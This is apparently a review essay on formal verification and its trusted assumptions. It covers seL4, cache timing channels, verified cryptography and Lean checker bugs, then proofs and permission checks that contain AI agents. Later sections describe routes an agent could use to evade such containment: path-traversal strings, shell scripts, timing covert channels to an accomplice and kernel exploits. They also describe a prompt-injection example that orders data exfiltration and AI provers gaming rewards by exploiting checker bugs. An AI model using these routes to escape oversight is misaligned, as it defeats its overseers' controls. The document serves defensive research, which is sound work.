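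Devices with direct memory access create more work for whoever installs the kernel, because their drivers need their own proofs. An ordinary driver runs as a user program and cannot break the kernel's security, but on some processors it might still halt the machine by writing to a hardware register meant only for reading. The project advises verifying such drivers or putting a verified component in front of them to check what they do.

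*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports progress on driver verification. Its drivers run on LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, and a verified compiler translates them into machine code. But no single theorem yet joins the proof about the driver to the proof about the compiler. Nor has anyone verified the behavior of each seL4 system call that the drivers' support library uses.

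### Timing

Somebody could in principle check each of these assumptions, but the seL4 project already knows that the one about side channels is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can pass, and the project adds, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem still holds for the channels in the model, which include all the places inside the kernel where one program could leave data for another to find, but not timing. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity do not need this assumption.

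A program can learn another program's secret by timing its own reads from a shared processor cache. Suppose reading a value takes 4 processor cycles if it is in the cache and 200 if it has to be fetched from main memory. A spying program fills two sections of the cache with its own data. A second program then reads from one address if its secret bit is 0 and from another if it is 1. Each address uses a different one of the two sections, so the read pushes the spying program's data out of only one of them. When the spying program reads its data again, the slower section reveals the bit. It never touches the other program's memory, and every access is legal. If the formal model has no clock, an observer in the model sees no difference between the two values of the bit, so the second program passes a test of noninterference.

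An operating system can narrow this channel by clearing the cache whenever it switches programs, or by giving each program its own part of the cache. Researchers working on seL4 call this time protection. It works only if the operating system's designers know every part of the processor that keeps traces of earlier activity, and most processors come with no guarantee that the designers can know this.

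A leakage contract states precisely what a program may reveal through timing on a given processor, so that programmers know what to keep independent of their secrets. *Granite* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that a processor design satisfies its contract. The contract takes about 700 lines and covers part of the RISC-V instruction set, and the work extends to processors with branch predictors, exceptions and interrupts, which all complicate timing. Users no longer have to trust the processor's detailed design, but they still have to trust the contract, the definition of what an attacker can observe, a simplified model of memory and the tool that writes the design out for chip makers. If someone connects the hardware proof to a proof about the software, users will no longer have to trust the contract either.

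This advance applies only to processors that engineers have designed and proved this way, and most software runs on others. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes how a compiler can also turn cryptographic code carefully written to run in constant time into code whose path depends on a secret. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, does not prove that its compiled cryptographic library is free of side channels, and asks customers concerned about this to contact the company before using the library.

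### Verified cryptography and compression

Cryptographic libraries are some of the most widely used verified software. Parts of HACL\*, which Bhargavan helped to build, are in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code, and the compiler adds 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for example when they ran the library on untested types of computer. As in Fonseca and colleagues' study, most of the known problems came from a small unproved part of the code.

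Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, had a similar failure in November 2025. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the engineer Filippo Valsorda found that the library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two different computers. For hashing, libcrux uses an instruction that some processors lack, and on those processors it ran an unverified substitute. The substitute passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the result without raising an error. Bhargavan takes responsibility for the bug, which was in code that never ran on the test machines.

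The audit also found a bug in the unverified wrapper around a verified decryption function. When the function received a damaged message, it correctly returned an error. The wrapper was supposed to pass the error on, but the line that did this was commented out, and the wrapper crashed the program instead. An attacker could therefore stop the service with one bad message.

Cryspen and Symbolic Software agree about the bug in the substitute code but dispute how far the failures extend into the proved part. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software replied with a post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), "CE Labs" being its name for Cryspen. By April, its *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects and attributed them to wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound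 axioms as well as unverified wrappers. An unsound axiom is a premise that makes false theorems provable, so if this count is right, some users were relying on results that nobody had really proved. Cryspen sells verification and Symbolic Software sells audits, so each has an interest in the answer.

A cleaner experiment tested lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte always gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blog's author removed the proofs and documentation, so that the code did not look verified, and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code in about 105.8 million runs, but it did find two bugs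 elsewhere.

One failure was in the ZIP archive parser, which had no proofs. The parser accepted the size stated in an archive's header without checking it. When a 156-byte file gave its size as several exabytes, the parser requested more memory than the computer had and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, sums start again from zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. A malicious file could set n to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and then

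n + 24 = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime therefore set aside about 23 bytes and then accepted far more data than would fit, overwriting the memory that followed. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April, with checks on similar calculations so that a future overflow will cause a crash rather than a security hole.

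### Mistakes in the proof checker

The seL4 project thinks it very unlikely that its proof checker has accepted a false proof, which is reasonable for an Isabelle proof written in good faith. Lean, another proof assistant, had problems over two months in 2026. Openwall (2026), a computer-security project, reports that on 25 July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independent checker used to guard against mistakes in the kernel.

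Three days later, a researcher traced the result to a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes for the version of Lean that fixed it, a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Nanoda had a different bug instead, and a single false proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug, which allowed a few lines to pass as a proof of the theorem. The genuine Lean proof is 13 million lines long.

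Bugs like these matter most when the person or program writing the proof has a reason to cheat, because a mathematician who makes an ordinary mistake is unlikely to stumble on them. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove, and the same reward could favour exploiting a bug in the checker. They also describe an easier way to go wrong that involves no bug. Researchers gave an AI system the false step "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51" (the answer should be 45) and asked for a formal version. The system made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion became provable.

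### A precisely stated scope

A proof is still useful if users can find out what it covers. Anthropic and Theorem's October 2026 proofs for 123 libraries are a good example of a carefully stated scope. The libraries already had fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test includes a harness, a short program that passes an input to some of the library's functions. A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows, but these are always a small fraction of the possible inputs. Even the 105.8 million runs against lean-zip would cover only about 2.5% of the possible four-byte files.

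Anthropic and Theorem used the harnesses as specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports a proof that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, whatever the modelled operating system replies and however it arranges memory. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and check that the result matches the original, and for those the proof also establishes the match. The engineers can raise the 64-megabyte limit by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof.

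The claim covers only the calls that the harness makes. If a harness always gives a library a fresh buffer, the theorem does not cover a company's program that uses the same buffer twice, even if the library is the same. The harness and the wording of the theorem are part of the trusted base, because the proof establishes only what they state. The formal model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux is also part of the trusted base, and EconoTimes describes it as covering single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic and Theorem also published specifications for programs they had failed to prove, which makes the limits of their results easier to see.

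The largest gap is between the modelled computer and the ones people use. Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library, glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder such a setup is to model. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the glibc version for the x86 processor that Leip's team used.

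The team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc, from startup to exit. Their theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before any of the program's own code runs.

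## Proving an agent framework safe for every action the AI could choose

A proof that a program handles every input safely holds no matter who supplies the input or why. Moon and Varshney apply this idea to AI agents in a May 2026 preprint. The program is an agent framework, the software that carries out the actions an AI model chooses, and the input is whatever the model produces.

Most work on agent safety tries to improve or inspect the AI model itself, by training it to behave well, attacking it with hostile prompts or reading its written reasoning. Moon and Varshney object that all these methods depend on assumptions about learned behaviour that nobody can prove, and they cite experiments in which such assumptions turned out to be false. They prefer the approach of nuclear engineers, who design control rods to fall into the reactor by gravity when the operators lose control, whatever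 the cause.

Researchers discussed verified containment for AI well before agents were common. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, drew an agent in a secure box with restricted input and output. Kumar thought the box would be useful for experiments and as a fallback, but not "a complete solution to control". Moon and Varshney add a general theorem and a machine-checked example, which they believe is the first proof of this kind about an agent framework.

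### An AI model that can return anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, the language AWS used for its authorization engine. A Dafny programmer can declare a procedure with a return type but no code. The verifier then has no information about the returned value except its type, so it has to check the rest of the program for every value of that type, a technique programmers call "havoc".

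Moon and Varshney declare the AI model this way. The model receives the framework's current state and returns an action. The action type lists everything the agent can request, along with details such as a file path. The proof contains no statement about how the model was trained, what its goals are or whether an attacker controls it.

A real agent reads the result of each action before it chooses the next, so the theorem counts any function from the history so far to the next action as a possible AI. Even an agent that learns from each refusal and plans twenty steps ahead produces one sequence of actions in any given run, and the proof covers every sequence. This includes agents that make random choices, because each run still produces a single sequence once those choices are made.

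*Lean4Agent* (2026) instead verifies agent workflows using assumptions about how the language model carries out its steps. This allows proofs about the work itself, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Under havoc, where the AI may choose any action, all the protection has to come from the framework's refusals.

### Rules that a boundary can enforce

The framework can block an action only if it can detect that the action breaks a rule. Moon and Varshney therefore restrict their method to boundary-enforceable properties, which are rules that software can check using the requested action, its arguments and the recorded state, without interpreting what a text means or how it affects its reader.

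A shop might let an agent issue refunds under the rule "Refund at most £500 a day." This rule is boundary-enforceable because the framework can check whether a request would take the day's total over the limit. If the agent has already refunded £430, the framework can allow a request for £60 but must reject one for £80. The rule "Refund only customers who deserve it" isn't boundary-enforceable, because the request doesn't establish whether the customer deserves a refund.

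Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most serious failures have to cross a boundary that software can check. Their examples include connecting to a forbidden network address, making an irreversible payment, deleting files and tampering with monitoring. The method does not cover truthfulness or resistance to persuasion.

Recording somebody's judgement as part of the state can move this line a little. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's agent and wants a suitable hotel. No formula defines "suitable", so the family and the agency agree in advance on an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and the system records its ratings. The rule becomes "book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7", which a program can check. But the guarantee then covers only the recorded rating, so if flattering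 photographs mislead the expert, the family may get a bad hotel even though the agent followed every rule.

### The theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a transition system. In state s, the AI chooses an action a. The framework then produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. An event is something the framework does to the outside world, such as reading a file, and a refusal is an event with no effect. Every action must lead to some next state, so the framework always has a response.

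The policy is a condition on all four of these:

Π(s, a, e, s′).

Because the event is included, the policy restricts what the framework does as well as what it records. A framework that refused everything would satisfy any reasonable policy, so the theorem does not show that an agent is useful.

The proof uses two transition systems. One is an abstract model, which should be simple enough for a person to read and judge. The other is an operational model of the implementation, with all its bookkeeping. Write m for a state of the abstract model, c for a state of the operational model, and ~ for "corresponds to". The theorem has four conditions:

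1. The abstract model is safe. For every possible sequence of actions, each of its steps satisfies its policy, Π<sub>M</sub>.
2. The two starting states correspond: m<sub>0</sub> ~ c<sub>0</sub>.
3. Suppose m ~ c, and on action a the operational model can go from c to c′ with event e. Then on the same action the abstract model can go from m to some m′ with some event f, where m′ ~ c′ and f ~ e.
4. For every such pair of steps, Π<sub>M</sub>(m, a, f, m′) implies Π<sub>I</sub>(c, a, e, c′), where Π<sub>I</sub> is the policy for the implementation.

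If all four hold, every step of the operational model satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any run of the operational model. By condition 2, the run's starting state has an abstract counterpart. Applying condition 3 to each step in turn gives a matching abstract step. Together these steps form an abstract run with the same actions. Condition 1 covers every sequence of actions, so each abstract step satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>. By condition 4, each step of the original run then satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

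Condition 3 requires every step of the implementation to have a counterpart in the abstract model, which prevents the implementation from doing anything the model doesn't include. Suppose a programmer's mistake made the framework send an email whenever the agent read a file. If the abstract model had no corresponding step, condition 3 would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem connects two mathematical descriptions, and a corollary extends it to the deployed system. If every externally visible effect of the running software is represented by an event in the operational model, then every such effect satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>. This follows directly from the theorem, but the condition is a large assumption. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, and it is their version of complete mediation.

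*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar theorem that splits this assumption in two. Every effect must cross a checkpoint, and each tool's description must include everything the tool can do. Descriptions of other companies' services are approximations based on documentation, program analysis and observed behaviour. A wrong description breaks the guarantee "silently", because every check still passes.

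### PocketFlow

PocketFlow, the framework that Moon and Varshney verified, has only about 100 lines of code. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of tasks joined by labelled arrows. The framework runs a task, then follows the arrow whose label matches the action the task returned to reach the next task. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their centre.

The verified version accepts four kinds of action, and its policy has three rules. The framework may read a file only if the file's path is under a chosen workspace folder. It may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowed list. It may take another step only while the agent is within a set limit.

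In this invented example, the workspace is /work/, the allowed tools are "search" and "summarise", and the agent has steps left but has not read any files yet. The table traces two requests it might make next.

| | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Action, a | read /work/report.txt | read /home/keys.txt |
| Check | the path starts with /work/ | the path does not start with /work/ |
| Event, e | a file read | no effect |
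| Recorded reads in s′ | /work/report.txt | none |
| Why the policy holds | the file read obeys the rule | the framework did not read a file |

The check examines only the file path, so no explanation the agent gives with the second request, however persuasive, can change the result.

AI models wrote most of the proof. Moon and Varshney built a seven-stage pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the operational model and the proof. The pipeline is itself a PocketFlow agent. They ran it four times on two small agents, one that read files and one that looked up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

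Checking is fast enough that a developer could repeat the proof after every change. But PocketFlow is tiny, and Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

The Dafny compiler turned the verified code into Python, which Moon and Varshney tested with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions. The Python code recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler, but it cannot show that nothing bypassed the framework. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) explains that if an effect can occur through an unobserved bypass, the checked route's records look the same whether or not anyone has used the bypass.

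### How a verified framework can still fail

Moon and Varshney list three possible sources of a safety failure. The implementation might not match the abstract model, an effect might reach the outside world without passing through the framework, or the policy might not express what people wanted. Dafny can detect only the first, because the proof fails when the implementation doesn't match the model.

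A bug in Dafny itself could cause a failure, and Moon and Varshney include the verifier and compiler in their trusted base, along with the small piece of unproved code that passes actions to the framework. Their theorem applies to the operational model, which leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware. The code that turns the AI model's text into an action needs less trust than one might expect, because the framework still checks the resulting action. If the code misreads a request, the agent may take the wrong permitted action but not a forbidden one. That protection fails only if the unproved code can affect the outside world directly.

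The file rule shows how easily a policy can miss its purpose. The published theorem guarantees that every path the framework records for a file read starts with the name of the workspace folder. But operating systems interpret ".." in a path as "the folder above". The path

/work/../home/keys.txt

starts with /work/ and leads to /home/keys.txt. Unless some other part of the system works out the real location first, the agent can read a file outside the workspace while the theorem remains true. A shortcut inside the workspace that points to a file elsewhere would have the same effect. The zoo had this problem with the climber.

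*Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system with a core proved in Lean, and points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Moon and Varshney found a case in which a rule was present and proved but applied to nothing.

### The rule with nothing to check

Moon and Varshney's pipeline starts from a fixed template with fields for file reads, tool calls and the step count. An AI model uses the template to write safety rules for a particular agent. The pipeline hides the agent's code from the model during this step, because a model with access to the code might write rules that just describe what the code already does. Any code satisfies a description of itself, so the proof would be worthless. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible.

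The document agent was supposed to open only documents on a list called allowed_docs, but the template had no field for documents. With the code hidden, the AI model worked around this by recording each document in the tool_calls field and checking it with the rule about allowed tools. The rule still restricted the agent to the allowed documents, even though the names were wrong.

With the code visible, the AI model recognised that documents are not tool calls. It left tool_calls unchanged at every step, so the field was always empty. The rule required that

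for every j with 0 ≤ j < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[j] is in allowed_tools,

where |tool_calls| is the number of entries in the list. With zero entries there is no such j, and the statement is true whatever the agent does. The agent could open a document called "salaries" that was not on its list, and this proof would be exactly as valid as before.

Moon and Varshney used three checks to catch bad specifications. The file had to be well-formed Dafny, and verification had to fail both when the pipeline removed the substance of the proof and when it inserted a plausible mistake. The empty rule passed all three because those changes broke other parts of the proof, and none of the checks tested whether each safety rule had something to apply to. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a rule governs can contain something in some state the agent can reach.

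That would catch an empty list but not a list of the wrong things, so someone still has to read the rules. *Stateful Services*, a tutorial for the verification language F\*, calls this a "non-trivial task" when an AI agent has written the specification.

### Short lists and command shells

Limiting what an agent can do makes the specification easier to read and the guarantee stronger. Suppose an agent can only read files in one folder and call two harmless tools. It cannot make a payment because its action type has no action for paying, so the framework doesn't need to detect payment attempts or infer the agent's motives.

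A command shell is at the other extreme. It is a text interface through which programmers can make a computer run almost any program. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studies the source code of eleven coding agents. One of them, a simple agent called mini-SWE-agent, passes each action to subprocess.run(), a Python function that runs other programs.

When an agent can use a shell, its action type has in effect one entry, "run this command", and the command can be any text. If the agent may read only files under /work/, the framework can block "cat /home/keys.txt", which would print a forbidden file. But the agent can also run a script that assembles the same path from fragments, or one that downloads its instructions. No checker can determine in advance what every possible script will do. The framework could block every command it cannot analyse, but that would again limit the agent to a short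 list of actions. If it permits those commands, the theorem guarantees little more than that the agent ran commands. Moon and Varshney say that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is as safe as the shell is.

Counting the kinds of action can be misleading, however, because a tool may do more than its name suggests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes the effects a call requests, Req(a), from the effects it produces when it runs in state S, Eff(S, a). The check is sound only if

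Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a),

so that everything the call does is among the things the monitor approved. Suppose the maker of the "summarise" tool releases an update that sends each text to an outside company for processing. The agent still makes the same call and the list still has two tools, but private documents now leave the computer.

Another option is to put the check at a lower level. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where the agent's isolated process exchanges data with the rest of the system, because a monitor that handles tool calls sees "only the actions an agent declares". This works even for an agent with a shell. But a low-level check may miss too much of what an action means. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of encrypted web traffic, where a check in the operating system's kernel can identify which server the agent contacts, but not whether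 the agent is fetching a record or deleting it. Moon and Varshney recommend a verified framework above a sandbox, an arrangement in which each level can catch some of what the other misses.

Ciliberto and colleagues try to allow more complicated rules without a fixed list of acceptable actions. Their agent must submit a proof with each tool call, and a program called the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is correct. For example, the travel agent can divide a total budget of €2,000 among bookings in any way, provided it proves each time that its total commitments, including possible fees, stay within the budget. The agent has to find the proof, which may be difficult, while the Airlock only has to check it. The Airlock still relies on an accurate description of what each tool does.

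A narrow interface makes an agent less useful. A coding agent that cannot run programs cannot test its own code, so many developers will want to give it a shell. Moon and Varshney's method leaves that choice to developers but makes it visible in a list of permitted actions. People can read and argue about such a list, which they cannot do with the effects of training on an AI model.

### Does the guarantee weaken as AI improves?

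Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". Moon wrote in an announcement for a seminar on the work that the proof applies whether the AI is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial".

For actions inside the formal model, the proof holds however capable the AI is. If a superintelligent AI requests /home/keys.txt, it gets the same refusal as a weak one, because the proof covers every request that either could make. A more capable AI does not add any actions to the action type. Few other AI safety methods have this property. A behavioural test, for example, may become worthless when a new version of the AI can recognise it.

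The deployed agent is a different matter, because its safety also depends on effect exclusivity. Let q be the probability that the system contains a usable way around the framework, and g the probability that the agent finds and uses it if it exists. The probability of a failure by this route is

q × g.

As an invented example, suppose q is 5%. If a weak agent would find the bypass one time in a hundred, the risk is 0.05%. If a strong agent would find it nine times in ten, the risk is 4.5%, which is 90 times as high even though the software and the theorem are the same. The upper bound from the zoo example is also the same, because it depends on q but not on g. The weak agent's risk is far below that bound because it rarely notices the false assumption, and a strong agent removes most of that margin.

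Such bypasses can go unnoticed for a long time. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that researchers disclosed in April 2026. It let an ordinary program gain full control of the computer, and it had been there for nearly a decade. During that time, an agent running on an affected machine could have escaped if it had been able to find the flaw and run code that exploited it.

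A more capable agent might also increase q itself. Effect exclusivity concerns every externally visible effect "available to the agent", and what is available depends partly on the agent's skill. For instance, an agent might pass a secret to an accomplice by varying the time between its permitted requests. This effect is available in practice only to an agent that can invent or use such a code, and for that agent the assumption is false, even though the framework is unchanged.

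Moon and Varshney would reply that the remaining uncertainty, whether the formal description matches the running system, is an engineering question about ordinary code. Engineers can audit the code and repair any mismatch, and Moon and Varshney expect the effort to depend on the size of the framework, not on the AI's ability. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar argument about their system. None of its assumptions mentions the agent, so engineers can justify each one once, before anyone chooses which agent to run.

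The reply is persuasive where engineers can remove a whole class of routes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes increasingly strong ways to do this. Developers can put the check at the one point where the framework calls its tools. They can also run a program that searches the code for calls that skip the check, though it misses some, including those inside other companies' software. The strongest method uses the operating system. In one demonstration, the tool ran in a network compartment whose only route to the outside was through the checking program, and the tool's attempt to connect directly failed. Finding a forgotten function call in the framework would not help an agent there, because it would still have to defeat the operating system.

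A verified operating system could make this stronger. In their ranking of safety methods, Moon and Varshney credit sandboxes with only "empirical" guarantees, based on testing. That is true of the Linux sandboxes they discuss, but it overlooks two verified systems, seL4 and AWS's isolation engine. If a verified kernel gave the agent's process no network access, part of effect exclusivity would be a theorem about the kernel, though only for the channels in the kernel's formal model.

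It is harder to be sure that a list of routes is complete. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls inside its kernel. An earlier version of the work claimed to check all 123 paths between agents and the system. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 paths and found that six reached files or other resources without any check. Son published the correction and plans to close the gaps, as the engineering argument predicts. But the earlier count had also looked complete, and a capable agent could have used the unchecked paths before Son found them.

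Improvements in AI also help defenders. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system settled 597 of 600 verification conditions, the statements that must be true for code to be correct. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a method that has produced machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms. Proofs about larger frameworks should therefore become much easier to produce. However, this work starts from a formal statement of what to prove, so it will not reveal a channel that the statement leaves out.

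Developers need to attack the whole system to find missing channels. In the attack described on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent found the bug in Lean's runtime. A company can do this with the most capable AI it has before it deploys an agent in the same framework. It would have to repeat the search whenever a tool changes or a better AI model arrives, even if the framework and its proof stay the same.

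## Permission checks on an agent's tool calls

Few companies will verify an agent framework themselves, but many already run agents and can buy a permission check for their tool calls. AWS made one available to all its customers in March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the check runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

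AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* starts from the same premise as Moon and Varshney's containment proof, that the AI model is untrusted and should be controlled at the point where its output becomes an action. AWS provides rules that always return the same answer for the same request, but no theorem about the whole agent.

### One request for a discount

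Suppose an online shop's agent is helping a customer who wants a bulk discount. The AI model writes a tool call named ApplyBulkDiscount, with an order quantity of 60 and a list of product types. The agent sends the call to the AgentCore Gateway, a server that stands between the agent and its remote tools. The gateway passes the call to a policy engine, which checks it against rules in Cedar, AWS's policy language.

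AWS's example rule permits the discount if the customer is in the Platinum tier and the order has at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. The gateway forwards the call to the discount tool only if the rules allow it. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse, and it refuses calls to those tools even if the agent guesses their names.

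In this rule, the customer's tier comes from a signed token, which is a packet of facts about the user with a digital signature. The AI model cannot change the token without invalidating the signature, so no customer can persuade it to promote them to Platinum. The order quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call.

AWS points out that the rule still limits the values the AI model writes, because the engine will reject a quantity of 40 no matter why the model wrote it. But the engine tests the number in the call, which may not be the number in the order. If a Platinum customer orders 5 items and persuades the agent to write 60, the rule permits the discount. It also permits a discount on a limited edition if the model leaves that product type off the list. The discount tool will catch these errors only if it checks the call against the order. The shop could avoid the problem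 by having the agent send only an order number and taking everything else from its own database.

### Routes around the gateway

AWS states that enforcement applies to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". The gateway blocks this traffic by default, but it doesn't block traffic that takes another route. If a developer has also given the agent a database password, or a tool that runs Python and can open network connections, the agent can change the price of the order directly, and the policy engine will neither refuse the change nor log it.

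This is complete mediation again, and here the customer has to provide it. The shop can set its tools to accept calls only from the gateway, and keep the passwords where the agent cannot read them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions that the service works with security groups, which control traffic inside a customer's private cloud network. A customer could use these to close other routes to the tools, but a Cedar rule cannot show that they are all closed.

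Cedar also evaluates each call in isolation. AWS left loops and stored state out of the language to make rules quick to evaluate and easy to analyse, so a rule that allows refunds under $500 allows the twentieth such request just as it allowed the first. For rules that depend on earlier calls, AWS has added a second language, Dogwood. Within one session, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. It can also use a score from a separate detector for harmful content or prompt attacks, but the rule's reliability then depends on the detector's accuracy.

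### What is proved and what is trusted

Several research systems from 2026 also keep a record of earlier calls, and some include proofs about that record. *Agenra* uses the example of an agent that should send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Its core, written and proved in Lean, records which tool produced each value, which address the company directory gave for Alice, and how many sends remain. It deducts the send before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt uses up the send and the agent cannot keep retrying. A reviewer's approval covers one exact call, so the agent needs a new approval if it edits the message afterwards.

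Loosening a quota of this kind can block a job that the old policy allowed. Suppose the policy lists two permissions, one deletion of file B and then one deletion of file A, and the monitor always charges the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator now widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A uses up that permission, because it is listed first, and the agent can no longer then delete B. It can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade. Agenra can check in advance whether a revision would block a job that used to work. Among 51 revisions that its developers wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every job working and none of the 30 that did not.

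*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the command shell, where Moon and Varshney's theorem guarantees very little. Tether runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command works on a disposable layer over the file system, while Tether holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. From these records, Tether works out a list of simple actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file". If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise it discards them.

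Tether also labels files by sensitivity, and the labels follow the data. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report file now carries the inventory's label.

The theorems about Tether's benchmark policy concern sequences of actions. Write exec(S, a) for the state that the system reaches from state S after the permitted actions in the list a. A policy is safe if

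bad(exec(S, a)) is false for every finite list a,

where "bad" describes the outcome that the policy should prevent. The proof is by induction: the starting state is not bad, and no permitted action leads from an acceptable state to a bad one. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such statements in Lean, including one that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machine.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from companies' existing policy documents. An AI model turns each clause into candidate rules, and ordinary code then checks for rules that cannot work. For instance, the model turned a clause requiring user authentication at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules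 for an airline and 13% for a shop.

These checks test a rule's structure, so a well-formed rule can still have the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made during successful jobs.

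| System | Proved | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | key properties of Cedar's specification | routing through the gateway, the signed tokens, the tools |
| Agenra | each permission stays within its quota; an approval serves at most one exact call | what the tools really do, the reviewers' judgement, the Python code around the Lean core |
| Tether | seven statements about action sequences of any length | the operating system, the recording of its calls, the translation of those calls into actions |
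| NOMOS | nothing | the AI model's reading of the policy, the choice of conditions that rules can use |

The meaning of a check often depends on the trusted parts. Agenra's core can prove that a message came from the tool that removes private fields, but not that the tool removed them. Its monitor can check that a reviewer approved a call and that nobody has used the approval before, but not that the reviewer was right. Tether's theorems cover the actions on its list, so if the translation misses an unusual way of copying a file, the copy doesn't get the label and a later upload looks harmless. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with generated programs and repaired the gaps they found, but they have not proved it correct.

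Another limit of NOMOS, which the other three largely share, is that it governs only tool calls. Yu and colleagues treat rules about what an agent may say as out of scope. If an agent wrongly tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable, NOMOS has no tool call to check.

### Prompt injection

An AI model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may mistake the material for instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send internal data to an outside address.

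A permission check does not need to recognise that line as an attack. Palumbo and colleagues' system records what each action depends on, and blocks an email to someone outside the company if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. This works if the monitor intercepts every action, the recorded dependencies are correct and the policy matches what the user wants.

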